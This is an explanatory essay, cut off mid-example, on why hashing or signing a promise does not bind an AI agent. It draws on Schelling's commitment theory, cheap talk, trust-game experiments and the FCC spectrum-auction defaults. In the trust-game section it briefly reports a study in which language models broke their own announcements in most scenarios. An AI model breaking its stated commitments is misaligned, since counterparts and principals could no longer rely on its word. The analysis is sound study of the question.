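# Why sealing or signing a promise does not bind an AI agent to keep it

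## What a sealed message fixes and what a strategic commitment changes

The word "commitment" has two technical meanings. In cryptography, a commitment is a short string that fixes a message without showing it. The sender can reveal the message later, and the receiver can check that nobody has swapped it. In game theory, a commitment is a visible step someone takes to remove some of their own later options or make them less attractive. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the game-theoretic meaning in the 1950s, and cryptographers formalised theirs in the 1980s for quite different purposes.

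The shared name causes confusion once AI agents start making promises to each other. An AI agent here is a program that acts on behalf of a person or company, its principal, and can seal and sign a message in a fraction of a second. If it writes "I will share the proceeds", then seals and signs that sentence, the promise looks binding. In one sense it is, because the agent can no longer claim to have written something else. If anything makes the agent share the proceeds, though, it is usually something outside the cryptography.

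### Sealing and signing a sentence

Suppose Alice is about to sell goods that Bob helped her find, and the buyer will pay into her account. She wants to fix a message today and reveal it after the sale. The message *m* is "I will share the proceeds". She also picks a random number *r*, about 39 digits long, and keeps it secret.

Alice then needs a hash function, a public procedure *H* that turns any text into a string of fixed length. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the output to the input, or to find two inputs that give the same output. The widely used SHA-256 gives 64 characters whatever the length of the text. Alice joins the random number to the message, computes

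*c = H(r, m)*

and sends Bob *c*. That is the commitment. To open it after the sale, she sends him *r* and *m*. Bob runs the same procedure on them and compares his result with the string he has held all along. If the two match, he accepts that this was her message from the start.

Cryptographers require such a scheme to be hiding and binding. Hiding means that Bob cannot learn the message from *c* before Alice opens it. Binding means that Alice cannot open *c* to any message other than the one she sealed. The random number keeps the message hidden. Without it, Bob could hash a few likely sentences ("I will share the proceeds", "I will keep the proceeds") and see which one gives *c*. If Alice sealed the first sentence and later wanted to pass off the second as her original message, she would have to find another number that produces the same 64 characters with it, and no feasible search will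 find one.

Bob's check uses only *c*, *r* and *m*, so it does not test whether Alice makes the bank transfer. If she opens the commitment honestly and then keeps all the money, the check still passes, because her message was "I will share the proceeds". She can also decline to open it, which leaves Bob with 64 characters from which he can learn nothing. Binding is very useful where the message itself settles the outcome, as with a sealed bid in an auction, but a promise concerns an act that has yet to happen.

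A digital signature gives evidence of where a text came from, which the hash *c* does not, because anyone could have computed it. To sign, Alice uses a secret key to produce a second string from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the federal standard for digital signatures. Its overview page, *Digital Signatures*, lists two assurances: that the claimed signatory signed the information, and that nobody has modified it since. The mathematics, however, shows only which key was used to sign. Linking that key to a particular person, company or program takes a further arrangement, and anyone who steals the key can produce equally valid signatures.

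NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (February 2023) describes one more use of a signature. The recipient can show it to a third party as evidence that the signatory produced it, which makes it hard for the signatory to disown the text later. Both assurances concern the past, namely who approved which words. A *sealed promise* is a statement about one's own future action that someone has hashed, signed or both, with nothing else attached. Everything the cryptography establishes about it was already true when it was sealed.

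### Schelling's account

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), Schelling recalled that the idea of commitment came to him in graduate school, from reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing the idea at work. The Cold War made it urgent. According to Fontaine's 2024 history of Schelling's thought, policy discussion in the mid-1950s focused on how the United States could demonstrate its commitment to the "free world", and Schelling's answer was to restrict one's own choices.

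Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, stated the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to get it for $16,000. Announcing that he will pay no more does little, because the seller knows that he would. So the buyer makes a recorded, legally enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house.

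Without the bet, the buyer comes out $2,000 ahead at a price of $18,000, so he would pay it, and a patient seller can hold out for it. With the bet, he would lose $3,000 at that price, so he would rather walk away. He now loses at least $1,000 at any price above $16,000 but still gains $4,000 at $16,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet makes it true that the buyer won't pay more than $16,000, so he can say so without deceiving anyone.

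The size of the forfeit matters. Had the buyer staked only $3,000, he would still have come out slightly ahead after paying it at any price below $17,000, and a seller who worked this out would have asked for nearly that much. Schelling (1980) makes the same point in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, with a small table of payoffs in which a player's commitment works only if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 2. With a smaller penalty, the other side can see that he will break the commitment anyway, so he only causes himself a loss by making it.

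A penalty is only one way to make a commitment. In the book, Schelling also counts any manoeuvre that removes the option of not following through, such as driving towards a crossing too fast to stop, and irrevocably handing the final decision to somebody who will want to follow through. He mentions the insurance company that takes over a motorist's claims, and explains in the essay that the insurer's threat to sue is more believable than the motorist's own because the insurer has later accidents to consider and a reputation to protect.

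A commitment changes the other side's behavior only if they know about it. If the seller never hears of the buyer's bet, he holds out for $18,000, and the buyer either loses the house or pays that price and forfeits $5,000, with nothing gained from the bet. Schelling calls the device a needless surrender of flexibility unless the buyer can make it fully evident to the seller. He also imagines two parties who bargain by letter, where each letter binds its writer on signing but takes days to arrive. Both may sign before reading the other's letter, leaving them with incompatible positions and no sale.

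A cryptographic commitment is meant partly to hide its contents, but a strategic commitment is useless unless the other party can see it. An unopened hash of "I will share the proceeds" gives Bob no reason to act differently, since for all he knows it seals the opposite sentence. Alice has to open it, or send the text in the clear with a signature, before her promise can affect his expectations.

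Schelling's own example shows a further weakness of contracts. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000. The third party does well to accept, because it would collect nothing from a sale at that price. A forfeit like this only moves money from one person to another, so if everyone involved can negotiate together, they can agree to cancel it. Schelling suggests placing bets with many people, so that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much. The question of who could release the promiser, and at what price, also applies to a deposit held by software.

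Schelling thought that saying something could be enough to commit a person under certain conditions. In a culture where everyone accepts "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, a buyer can commit himself by saying it before the seller does. A loud public declaration can also commit a negotiator if going back on it would ruin his standing and people would be sure to find out. In both cases the words bind because of a shared belief or a reputation that existed before anyone spoke. Schelling found no general substitute for these. He called it a "remarkable institutional fact" that persons and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves, and hashing and signing have not since provided one.

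Schelling's essay has a section on promises, which people need whenever an agreement leaves one side with a reason to cheat. His first example is a company's legal "right" to be sued. A firm that no one can sue will have trouble borrowing, because lenders can't enforce its promise to repay. His harder case is a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner, and a prisoner who would willingly swear never to inform on him. Both want the promise to be binding, but once free the prisoner has every reason to talk. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something, or do something in front of the kidnapper, that would expose him to blackmail. A signed oath of silence would not help, because it would prove only that the prisoner had sworn, and the kidnapper's worry is that he will talk anyway.

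Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies this reasoning to advanced AI systems that have to deal with one another. It finds weaknesses in automatic devices, delegates with different incentives, and reputation. An automatic device has to be simple for outsiders to trust it, and a simple device cannot represent most interesting contracts. Delegating a decision helps only if the others believe it has been delegated. Reputation fails when the stakes rise over time, since an agent may keep its word on small matters in order to break it on a large one. Leskelä also defines "commitment ability" more broadly than Schelling defines commitment, as an agent's ability to give others an accurate picture of what it will do. On that definition, an agent whose intentions others could reliably read would need no penalty. But reading those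 intentions is hard, particularly if one agent is more capable than the other and has something to hide.

### Cheap talk

Economists call messages with no strategic commitment behind them "cheap talk". *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines these as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". Such messages don't directly change anyone's payoffs or remove anyone's options. They have an effect only if the listener chooses to act on them.

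A sealed promise is still "nonverifiable" under the definition. Bob can verify the hash and the signature, but they confirm only the wording and the key. He needs to know whether Alice will share, and he cannot check that on the day she promises. Computing the hash does not exempt the promise from the definition either, since it takes very little computation, and the same amount for an honest promise as for a dishonest one.

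The formal theory of cheap talk began by showing that such talk can still be informative. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model in which an informed sender wants the receiver to believe something a little better than the truth. In Farrell and Rabin's version, a job applicant, Sally, has ability *t* and would most like her employer to think it is *t + b*. If the employer took precise claims at face value, she would exaggerate by *b*. If the employer adjusted every claim downward, she would raise her claim to compensate. The employer therefore can't rely on precise claims, though vague ones can still be informative.

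Suppose ability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, *b* is 0.1, and Sally says only whether she is below or above 0.3. The employer will guess the middle of the range she names, 0.15 or 0.65. If her ability is 0.2, she would like the employer to guess 0.3. The lower guess misses that by 0.15 and the higher one by 0.35, so her only possible lie exaggerates too much, and she does best to tell the truth. As *b* grows, her messages have to become vaguer, and with a large enough conflict of interest they convey nothing.

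Talk about one's own plans works similarly, and it is closer to promising. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together at any of three equally good restaurants. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and if she expects him there, she wants to go too. Farrell and Rabin call her message *self-committing* because once Roberto believes it, Susan has a reason to carry it out. It is also *self-signaling* because she wants him to believe it only if it is true. Two people with a shared language and these payoffs will eat together without signing anything.

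Suppose Susan and Roberto share a project in which each scores one point more by slacking, whatever the other does. Susan's message "I will put in high effort" fails both tests, because she would like Roberto to believe it whether or not she means it, and his belief gives her no reason to follow through.

Theorists disagree about the cases in between. Suppose two hunters each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the one hunting rabbits gets 8 and the one hunting stag gets nothing. "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to join her does best by hunting stag. But a hunter who secretly plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to believe it, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes the statement worthless. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talking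 would still do a good deal to get both hunters to hunt stag. So calling a promise cheap talk doesn't settle whether the promiser will keep it. It means that the message added no penalty and removed no option. If she keeps the promise, she does so because of what she already wanted or valued.

### Evidence and enforcement

In Schelling's account, enforcement requires at least an authority that can punish or coerce and a way to tell when punishment is called for. Signatures and hashes help with only part of the second requirement. They can record what the promiser said, but showing a breach also requires a record of what she did. Schelling gives the example of a voter who sells his vote in a secret election. Even with a signed and witnessed agreement, the buyer can't see how the man voted. He may have to base payment on the election result instead, which he can see but which one voter hardly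 affects.

A rough inequality keeps the two things apart. Let *g* be what a breach would gain, *L* the loss that someone would impose for it, and *q* the chance that the breach comes to light and the loss follows. A promiser who cares only about her own payoff keeps her word if

*q × L > g*

If a breach would gain her $100 and a court would make her pay $500, she keeps the promise as long as the chance of ending up in that court is above one in five. A signature that provides good evidence can raise *q* from 0.1 to 0.9, and may well decide what she does. If *L* is zero, raising *q* makes no difference. The same signed promise can therefore matter a great deal between two companies under a working contract law and hardly at all between two anonymous programs that will never meet again. The inequality no longer applies if the promiser has given up the option of breaching altogether.

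*L* can be the loss of future dealings rather than a penalty imposed by a court. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because a party that cheated would lose such dealings, and that people can create this incentive by splitting one large exchange into many small ones. If two donors have each agreed to give a million dollars on condition that the other does, they can take turns paying small instalments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment.

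When someone describes an agent as committed, it makes sense to ask what exactly was fixed, who could see it, what the agent would have gained and lost by breaking the commitment, and who or what would have carried out the consequence. Suppose the house buyer hashes and signs the sentence "I will pay no more than $16,000" instead of betting, then opens it in front of the seller. This fixes the wording, and the seller can see it as plainly as he could have seen the bet. Going up to $18,000 still leaves the buyer $2,000 better off than losing the house. If he had made the bet, going that high would also cost him $5,000, and a third party would have an enforceable claim to the money. Having only signed the sentence, he loses nothing by going higher unless his reputation is at stake, and nobody has a claim against him.

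## A sealed promise in a one-shot trust game

An investor has already lent $1 to a trustee and is deciding whether to add another $4. The trustee's business quadruples any money it holds. If she declines, she keeps her $4, and the trustee turns the first dollar into $4 and keeps that. If she invests, the trustee ends up with $20, which it can split evenly with her or keep.

| Investor | Trustee | Investor gets | Trustee gets |
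|---|---|---|---|
| declines | has no decision to make | 4 | 4 |
| invests | shares | 10 | 10 |
| invests | keeps everything | 0 | 20 |

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, used this story and these payoffs to test whether language models cooperate. In their version, the trustee chooses without seeing what the investor did. Here the investor moves first, the trustee sees that move, and the two never deal with each other again. The trustee could be a person or an AI agent acting for a company. Both players know the payoffs and at first care only about them.

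### The solution with and without the promise

We can solve a game like this by starting from the last decision. Once the $20 is in its account, the trustee can keep either $10 or all $20, so it keeps everything. The investor can work this out in advance. She declines, because investing would leave her with $0 and declining leaves her with $4. Each ends up with $4 when each could have had $10.

Game theorists call this pair of plans a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan is a best reply to the other's at every point where someone has to choose, including points the players never reach. The trustee never gets the chance to keep the $20, but the investor declines because the trustee plans to keep it.

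A sealed promise adds a stage to the game before the investor decides. The trustee writes "I will share", hashes the sentence with a random number, and signs it. The trustee then reveals the sentence and the number to the investor, who confirms that the hash matches and the signature is valid.

Suppose she then invests. The $20 arrives, and the trustee again compares 10 with 20. Its signature has not moved any money or given anyone else control of the account, so it can still keep everything and get 20. It does, and although the investor can prove that it broke its promise, she has nobody to show the proof to. She can foresee this too, so she declines to invest. She would also have declined if the trustee had signed "I will keep everything", or had signed nothing. The trustee gets 4 in each case, so the promise makes no difference to its payoff.

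The same argument applies with other payoffs, and to any game in which the players know each other's payoffs and one of them can send a message before it starts. If the message doesn't change any later options or payoffs, the players face the original game whatever the message says. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, they must therefore play some equilibrium of the original game after each message. The trust game has only one, so they play that one. In a game with several, the message can influence which equilibrium the players expect, but it can't create a new one. Hashing and signing don't change this, because they only limit what the trustee can later claim to have said.

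The argument assumes that later payoffs and options do not depend on the message, and that the trustee attaches no value to keeping its word. The first assumption fails once someone attaches a penalty to the promise. The second fails if the trustee dislikes breaking promises. If breaking one felt as bad to it as losing *k* dollars, keeping everything after promising would be worth 20 − *k*, and it would share whenever *k* exceeded 10. Many people seem to put some value on keeping their word even when nobody enforces it. Whether an AI agent does has to be tested. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models with costless announcements they could keep or break, and the models broke them in 56.6% of scenarios.

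The investor may also be unsure what kind of trustee she faces. If she thinks it will share with probability *s*, investing is worth 10*s* to her on average, so she invests only if *s* is above 0.4. Suppose that 30% of trustees would share regardless of what they had said, and that she knows this. Without any promise she declines, because investing is worth 3 on average and declining is worth 4. A sealed promise doesn't help, because the other 70% will seal one too. A trustee that means to keep everything gets 20 if she believes it and 4 if she doesn't, and it can produce a valid hash and signature as easily as an honest one. She therefore still puts the chance of sharing at 30%.

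Bracht and Feltovich (2009), in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, tested bare promises between people in a smaller trust game. The investor had 2 units, which quadrupled if she invested them, and the trustee then split the 8 units or kept them all. Students played five rounds and then ten more, changing partners every round. In some sessions, the trustee could first send a computer message saying whether they would split the units or keep them. Over the last ten rounds, investors invested 40.5% of the time with messages and 40.0% without them. Trustees who had received an investment split it 39.9% of the time with messages and 40.8% without.

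These people were clearly not the purely selfish players the theory assumes, who would never have split anything. Even so, the messages made almost no difference. That isn't strong evidence about promises in general, since the trustees could only choose from a fixed menu of messages, and Bracht and Feltovich point out that face-to-face talk had raised cooperation substantially in earlier experiments. But the result fits the prediction for a short standard message that anyone can send, such as an AI agent's signed "I will share".

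### Adding a stake

Suppose the trustee hands *d* dollars to a third party before the investor decides. If it shares, it gets the deposit back. If it keeps the $20, it loses the deposit with probability *p*, which may be less than 1 because the breach may never come to light or may be hard to prove. Sharing still gives the trustee 10, and keeping everything now gives it 20 − *pd* on average. It does better to share if

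*p × d > 10*

If a breach always costs the trustee its deposit, anything above $10 is enough. If *p* is 0.5, the deposit has to be more than $20, which is the most the trustee could take. If *p* is 0.1, it has to be more than $100. Once the deposit is large enough, the investor can see that the trustee will share, so she invests, even if none of a forfeited deposit would go to her.

The third party may also wrongly penalize a trustee that shares. Suppose such a trustee loses its deposit with probability *f*. Sharing is then worth 10 − *fd*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *f*) × *d* > 10. With *p* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.1, the deposit has to exceed $25, so an honest trustee loses more than $2.50 on average. If *p* and *f* are equal, no deposit is large enough.

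A signature can raise *p* if the third party needs to know what the trustee promised. If the trustee already forfeits the deposit by keeping the money under the deposit's terms, the signed promise is redundant. *Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007) reports an escrow experiment with the same 2-unit game, in which the trustees made no promises. They could put money into escrow, and lost it if they kept the proceeds. Keeping the proceeds gained them 4 units, so theory predicted that an escrow of 6 would deter them from keeping the proceeds and an escrow of 3 would not.

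When trustees could put up 6 units, they nearly always did. Investors then generally invested, and the trustees split the proceeds. When trustees could put up at most 3 units, splitting was much less common and became rarer as the rounds went on. A trustee that kept the proceeds and forfeited 3 units still had 5, compared with 4 from splitting.

In the early rounds, however, investors were much more willing to invest after a deposit of 3 when that was the most the trustee could offer than when the trustee could have chosen 6, apparently because they took it as a sign of good intentions. The trustees' later choices did not support that inference, and the investors eventually stopped making the distinction. The deposit was a real stake that the trustee had chosen voluntarily, but it was too small to change which choice earned the trustee more. A much larger stake on Ethereum in April 2023 had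 the same problem.

### Playing again

In the next version of the game, there is no deposit and the two play repeatedly. After each round, they play another with probability δ. The investor invests as long as the trustee has always shared, and never invests again after a single breach.

A trustee that always shares expects

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ)

If it keeps everything in this round, it gets 20 now and 4 in each later round, which comes to

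20 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 20 + 4δ / (1 − δ)

Sharing is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives

10 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 4δ = 20 − 16δ

so δ has to be at least 10/16, or 5/8. If the chance of another round is 0.8, always sharing is worth 50 and a breach is worth 36. If the chance is 0.5, always sharing is worth 20 and a breach is worth 24, so the trustee keeps the money.

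The investor's threat to refuse permanently is credible. After a breach, she expects the trustee to keep everything whenever she invests, so she refuses and gets 4 instead of 0. The trustee expects her never to trust it again, so it has no reason to return anything if she does invest. A shorter refusal is also enough to deter a breach if further rounds are likely enough. The trustee gains 10 from a breach and loses 6 in each round of refusal. At δ = 0.8, its expected loss is 8.64 from two rounds of refusal, which is too little, and 11.71 from three, which is enough.

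If both know which round will be the last, however, the trustee keeps everything in that round, so the investor declines. The trustee then has no trust to earn by sharing in the round before, so it keeps everything there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

Many AI agents will deal with a different stranger each time, so a breach has consequences only if later investors hear of it. Suppose they hear of it with probability *v*, and all refuse to invest if they do. The trustee weighs a gain of 10 from breaking the promise against an expected loss of 6*v*δ / (1 − δ), where δ is the chance of another round. If *v* is 0.5, δ has to be at least 10/13, or about 0.77, for the trustee to do as well by keeping the promise. If later investors always hear of a breach, 0.625 is enough.

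Bracht and Feltovich tested a simple version of this in a 2009 experiment. In some sessions, each new investor saw what the trustee had done the last time someone trusted it. Trustees then split 82.5% of the time, about twice as often as without this information, and investment rose from 40.0% to 63.3%. Adding messages made no significant difference. Everyone knew the number of rounds, so selfish and fully rational players would have reasoned back from the last round and ignored the information. The participants did not, but in the last round or two, splitting fell to about the level in the sessions without information.

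### Automatic execution

Suppose instead that the $20 goes straight into an account that a program controls. The program pays half to each party as soon as the money arrives, and neither the trustee nor the company behind it can change or stop the program. The trustee can no longer keep everything. The investor compares $10 with $4 and invests.

No one has to detect or punish a breach, and the investor and trustee never have to meet again. The trustee ends up with 10 instead of 4 because it has given up an option, which is a simple case of Schelling's paradox. The arrangement works only if the program controls the money. If a customer pays into the company's ordinary bank account, the program has nothing to divide. The investor must also be able to check that the program she has read is the one that will run.

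Letting the trustee decide first has a similar effect. Bracht and Feltovich describe an experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Walters in which a "peasant" decides how much to invest and a "dictator" decides how much of the proceeds to take. Both earned much more on average when the dictator had to fix the share before the peasant invested than when the dictator chose it afterwards.

### Where a bare promise can help

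In the repeated game, if δ is above 5/8, trust followed by sharing is an equilibrium, but so is permanent refusal. An investor who expects the trustee to keep everything in every round will always decline, and a trustee that expects her to decline has no reason to share. Because both outcomes are stable, a bare promise may help the players settle on the better one.

The stag hunt is a simpler case. Both hunters get 9 if they both hunt stag and 7 if they both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the one hunting rabbits gets 8 and the other gets nothing. If a hunter thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *q*, her expected payoff is 9*q* from stag and 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) from rabbits, so stag is the better choice only if *q* is above 7/8. Without talking, she might reasonably choose rabbits. Saying "I will hunt stag" could give her partner the confidence to join her, even though it changes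 none of the payoffs.

Aumann objected that a hunter would say "I will hunt stag" whatever she planned. Sealing the message does not answer this objection, because a hunter who has already decided to hunt rabbits can seal it as easily as anyone else.

One reply is that she would have little reason to decide on rabbits beforehand, because the statement is self-committing: if she expects to be believed, she does better hunting stag. Aumann can answer that she may not expect to be believed, and would then hunt rabbits but still make the statement, since she loses nothing by making it. The disagreement is over whether a plain statement can raise both hunters' confidence above 7/8, which can't be determined from the payoffs alone.

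Farrell and Rabin take their second reply from business. A firm could invite a competitor to join it in cutting output to raise prices, with each returning to full output if the other cheats. A firm that planned to cheat would still want its rival to accept, so Aumann's objection applies to this invitation too. Yet antitrust law forbids competitors from having such conversations about prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law. They add that the invitation would be more credible if a firm that cheated ended up sufficiently worse off than if the two had never colluded.

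By the same reasoning, the stag hunt needs only a small stake. Suppose a hunter who says nothing can expect the other to hunt rabbits. If she plans to hunt rabbits herself, she gets 7 by keeping quiet and 8 by falsely announcing stag. A guaranteed forfeit of slightly more than 1 makes the false announcement unprofitable, so the other hunter can believe an announcement backed by that much. In the trust game the forfeit had to exceed 10, because the trustee gained 10 by breaking a promise that the investor believed.

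### Binding oneself alone

In the trust game it is enough for one side to bind itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, doing so is a mistake. Tewolde and colleagues use these payoffs, with Alice's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Suppose Alice hands her decision to a program that will certainly cooperate, and proves this to Bob. Bob can now get 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting, so he defects. Alice's commitment is credible, but it leaves her with 0 instead of the 1 she would have got without it.

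If the trustee in the trust game publicly commits itself to sharing, the investor gets 10 by investing and only 6 by declining, so she invests. In the prisoner's dilemma, a commitment by Alice to cooperate does not change Bob's choice, because defecting is his dominant action, meaning the better one whatever she does. Tewolde and colleagues give this reason for listing a one-sided public commitment among the devices that cannot resolve social dilemmas, but it does not apply to the investor in their own trust game.

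Alice needs a conditional commitment. If her program cooperates when Bob cooperates and defects when he defects, Bob gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so he cooperates. The program has to receive Bob's move before making its own. If they move at the same time, it needs another reliable way to determine what he will do, such as reading a program that he has bound himself to.

Alternatively, they can sign an enforceable contract that takes effect only if both accept it. Suppose it requires each of them to pay the other $2 if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each has 2. If only Alice cooperates, she gets 0 from the game and $2 from Bob, who is left with 1. Each player now gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Neither risks anything by accepting, because if the other refuses, they play the original game.

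A one-sided offer of payment does less. Suppose only Alice binds herself, promising to pay Bob $1.50 if he cooperates. Bob then does better by cooperating whatever Alice does, but Alice still does better by defecting. Each ends up with $1.50, more than the $1 from mutual defection but less than the $2 from mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues cite a general result by Jackson and Wilkie that players' unilateral commitments to pay each other will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. They note that later work has therefore looked at contracts that players must accept before they take effect.

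The contract works because someone will collect the $2. If Alice and Bob only exchange signed copies of "I will cooperate if you do", defecting still gives each of them 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does.

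## Sealed moves and sealed bids, where the message does settle the outcome

Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors by message. If Alice sends "rock", Bob answers "paper" and wins. So she joins "rock" to a random number and sends him the hash. Bob replies "scissors", Alice reveals her word and the number, and she wins.

The trustee in the trust game sealed "I will share" in the same way, but still had to make a bank transfer afterwards. Alice has nothing left to do after sealing her word, because she and Bob had agreed on a rule that turns any two words into a result, which made the word itself her move.

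Alice could still refuse to open her sealed move. If Bob had replied "paper", she would have known she had lost and could have claimed that her computer had crashed. The players therefore need another rule, for instance that anyone who fails to open their move within a minute loses. Two friends can apply such a rule themselves, but strangers playing for money will want a referee or a program that holds both stakes.

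A sealed-bid auction can work the same way. Each bidder sends a hash of their bid before the deadline, everyone then opens their bids, and the auctioneer awards the item to the highest bidder. Nobody can change a bid after seeing the others. But a bidder could enter under three names, seal bids of $100, $80 and $61, and wait for the others to open theirs. If the highest of those is $60, she opens only her $61 bid and pays $39 less than her top bid. An auctioneer can discourage this by taking a deposit with every sealed bid and keeping it if the bid stays unopened.

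### Winning bids that went unpaid

An opened bid determines who has won and at what price. The winner must still choose whether to pay, which is the same choice the trustee faces. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had this problem with an auction that ended in 1996. It was selling 493 regional spectrum licenses for mobile telephone services, known as the C block, which it had reserved for small businesses. The bidding took place in open rounds, so the bids were already public and on record with the FCC, and a hash would have added nothing.

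Winning bids came to $10.2 billion, according to *Impending Defaults by Winning Bidders in the FCC's C Block Auction* (Moore, 1997), a memorandum for the Congressional Budget Office. Winners had to pay 10% in cash and the rest over ten years, at the government's own low interest rate. Two of them, including the fourth-largest bidder, missed even the down payment, and the FCC auctioned their licenses again that July. Pocket Communications, which had bid over $1.4 billion for 43 licenses, went bankrupt in March 1997.

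NextWave was the largest winner, with 63 licenses for $4.74 billion. It made its down payment and signed notes for the rest. *FCC v. NextWave and Artic Slope v. NextWave*, the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief for the FCC, gives the agency's side of what followed. The FCC suspended instalments in 1997 while it considered how to help the C-block winners. NextWave never resumed paying and filed for bankruptcy in June 1998. A bankruptcy court found that the licenses had been worth only about $1 billion when NextWave signed the notes, and ruled that NextWave could keep them for that price. An appeals court reversed the decision.

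NextWave's down payment would have been about $474 million. Moore estimated that the cheap credit lowered the effective price of a winning bid by 40%, which would bring NextWave's to about $2.8 billion. If the bankruptcy court's valuation was right, completing the purchase would have cost NextWave far more than the licenses were worth, even after subtracting the down payment.

After losing the appeal, NextWave offered to pay the present value of its whole debt at once. The FCC refused because, under its rules, the licenses had cancelled automatically when NextWave missed the final deadline in October 1998. The FCC auctioned the spectrum again, and by January 2001 other companies had bid $15.85 billion. NextWave's willingness to pay seems to have followed the market value of the licenses, although its bid had stayed the same. Musick (2005), in *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless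 Personal Communications Services*, suggests that payment by instalments had given bidders a reason to bid high and hope that they would later be able to pay.

The FCC had also planned for non-payment. Under its terms, each license depended on full and timely payment and would otherwise cancel automatically. But in January 2003 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that NextWave could keep its licenses, because bankruptcy law prohibits the FCC from revoking a bankrupt company's licenses for missed payments (UPI, 2003). In the opinion, quoted by eWeek, Justice Antonin Scalia described the FCC's position as a preference for selling on credit and cancelling licenses "rather than asserting security interests", which are a lender's claims on the property. Both sides had accepted the written penalty, but the FCC could not carry it out because bankruptcy law outranked the agency's rules.

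The companies that won the second auction did not pay either. Mark (2002) reported in *FCC to Grant Full Refunds on NextWave Auction* that, while the licenses were tied up in court, the FCC released the companies from about $16 billion of bids in November 2002 and offered to refund their deposits. The FCC and NextWave reached an agreement in 2004, and in early 2005 the FCC auctioned licenses that NextWave had returned. Musick found that the spectrum had gone unused in some places for almost a decade.

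Other spectrum auctions went better. Winners of the A and B blocks had to pay in cash soon after the bidding closed, and according to Musick they paid and began building their networks. In 1999 the FCC resold many of the returned C-block licenses without offering instalments, and all the small businesses that won them met their financial obligations. The FCC had also divided some of the licenses into smaller ones, so the payment terms may not be the only reason for the better results.

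Bidders have still defaulted since. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a later auction in which two bidders lost the small-business discounts they had claimed, then paid for some of their licenses and defaulted on 197 others. FCC rules make a defaulting bidder liable for the difference if the license later sells for less than the bid. A solvent bidder therefore saves nothing by defaulting when the price falls, but a bankrupt one may be unable to pay.

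### Why a hash does not create a first mover

In some games, a player does better by moving first and letting the other side see the move. Heller (2026), in *Commitment schemes and strategic credibility*, an online tutorial, argues that a hash can give a player this advantage "without requiring any external enforcement mechanism or trusted third party". One of Heller's examples is chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Alice's payoff comes first:

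| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Alice goes straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob sees that Alice has locked her steering wheel, he can swerve and get 1 or crash and get 0. He swerves, and she gets 5.

Suppose instead that she sends him a hash of "straight" and leaves it sealed. If Bob thinks she will swerve with probability *q*, swerving is worth 1 + 2*q* to him and going straight is worth 5*q*, so he swerves only if *q* is below 1/3. He can learn nothing about *q* from an unopened hash, so he has to choose as if they were moving at the same time. In chicken, Alice has no advantage until Bob knows that she is going straight, although Heller writes that revealing the action early would eliminate the strategic advantage.

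Suppose she opens the hash before Bob chooses. If they are playing by message and a referee counts her opened word as her move, she moves first and gets 5. She would also get 5 by sending the referee "straight" in plain text and copying Bob, so her advantage comes from the referee's rule and she doesn't need the hash.

If she is in a real car, she can still turn the wheel. If Bob goes straight after reading her message, she does better to swerve and get 1 than to crash. If he believes her and swerves, she wants to go straight, so the message might help them settle on the outcome she prefers. But Aumann's objection also applies here, because she would want him to believe the message even if she planned to swerve. Bob can also seal and open "straight". Each would then have valid proof of what the other had said, but they would still have to work out who would swerve.

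Heller's text presents chicken as the game where commitment is worth most, but the accompanying code calculates its value there as zero because it compares moving first with Alice's best simultaneous-move equilibrium, where she already gets 5. If the code instead used the equilibrium in which both drivers randomize, each swerving a third of the time and averaging 5/3, the gain would be 10/3.

### When the other side might misread the move

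Even when a player's move really is fixed, the other side has to find out what it is. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the slightest noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
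|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

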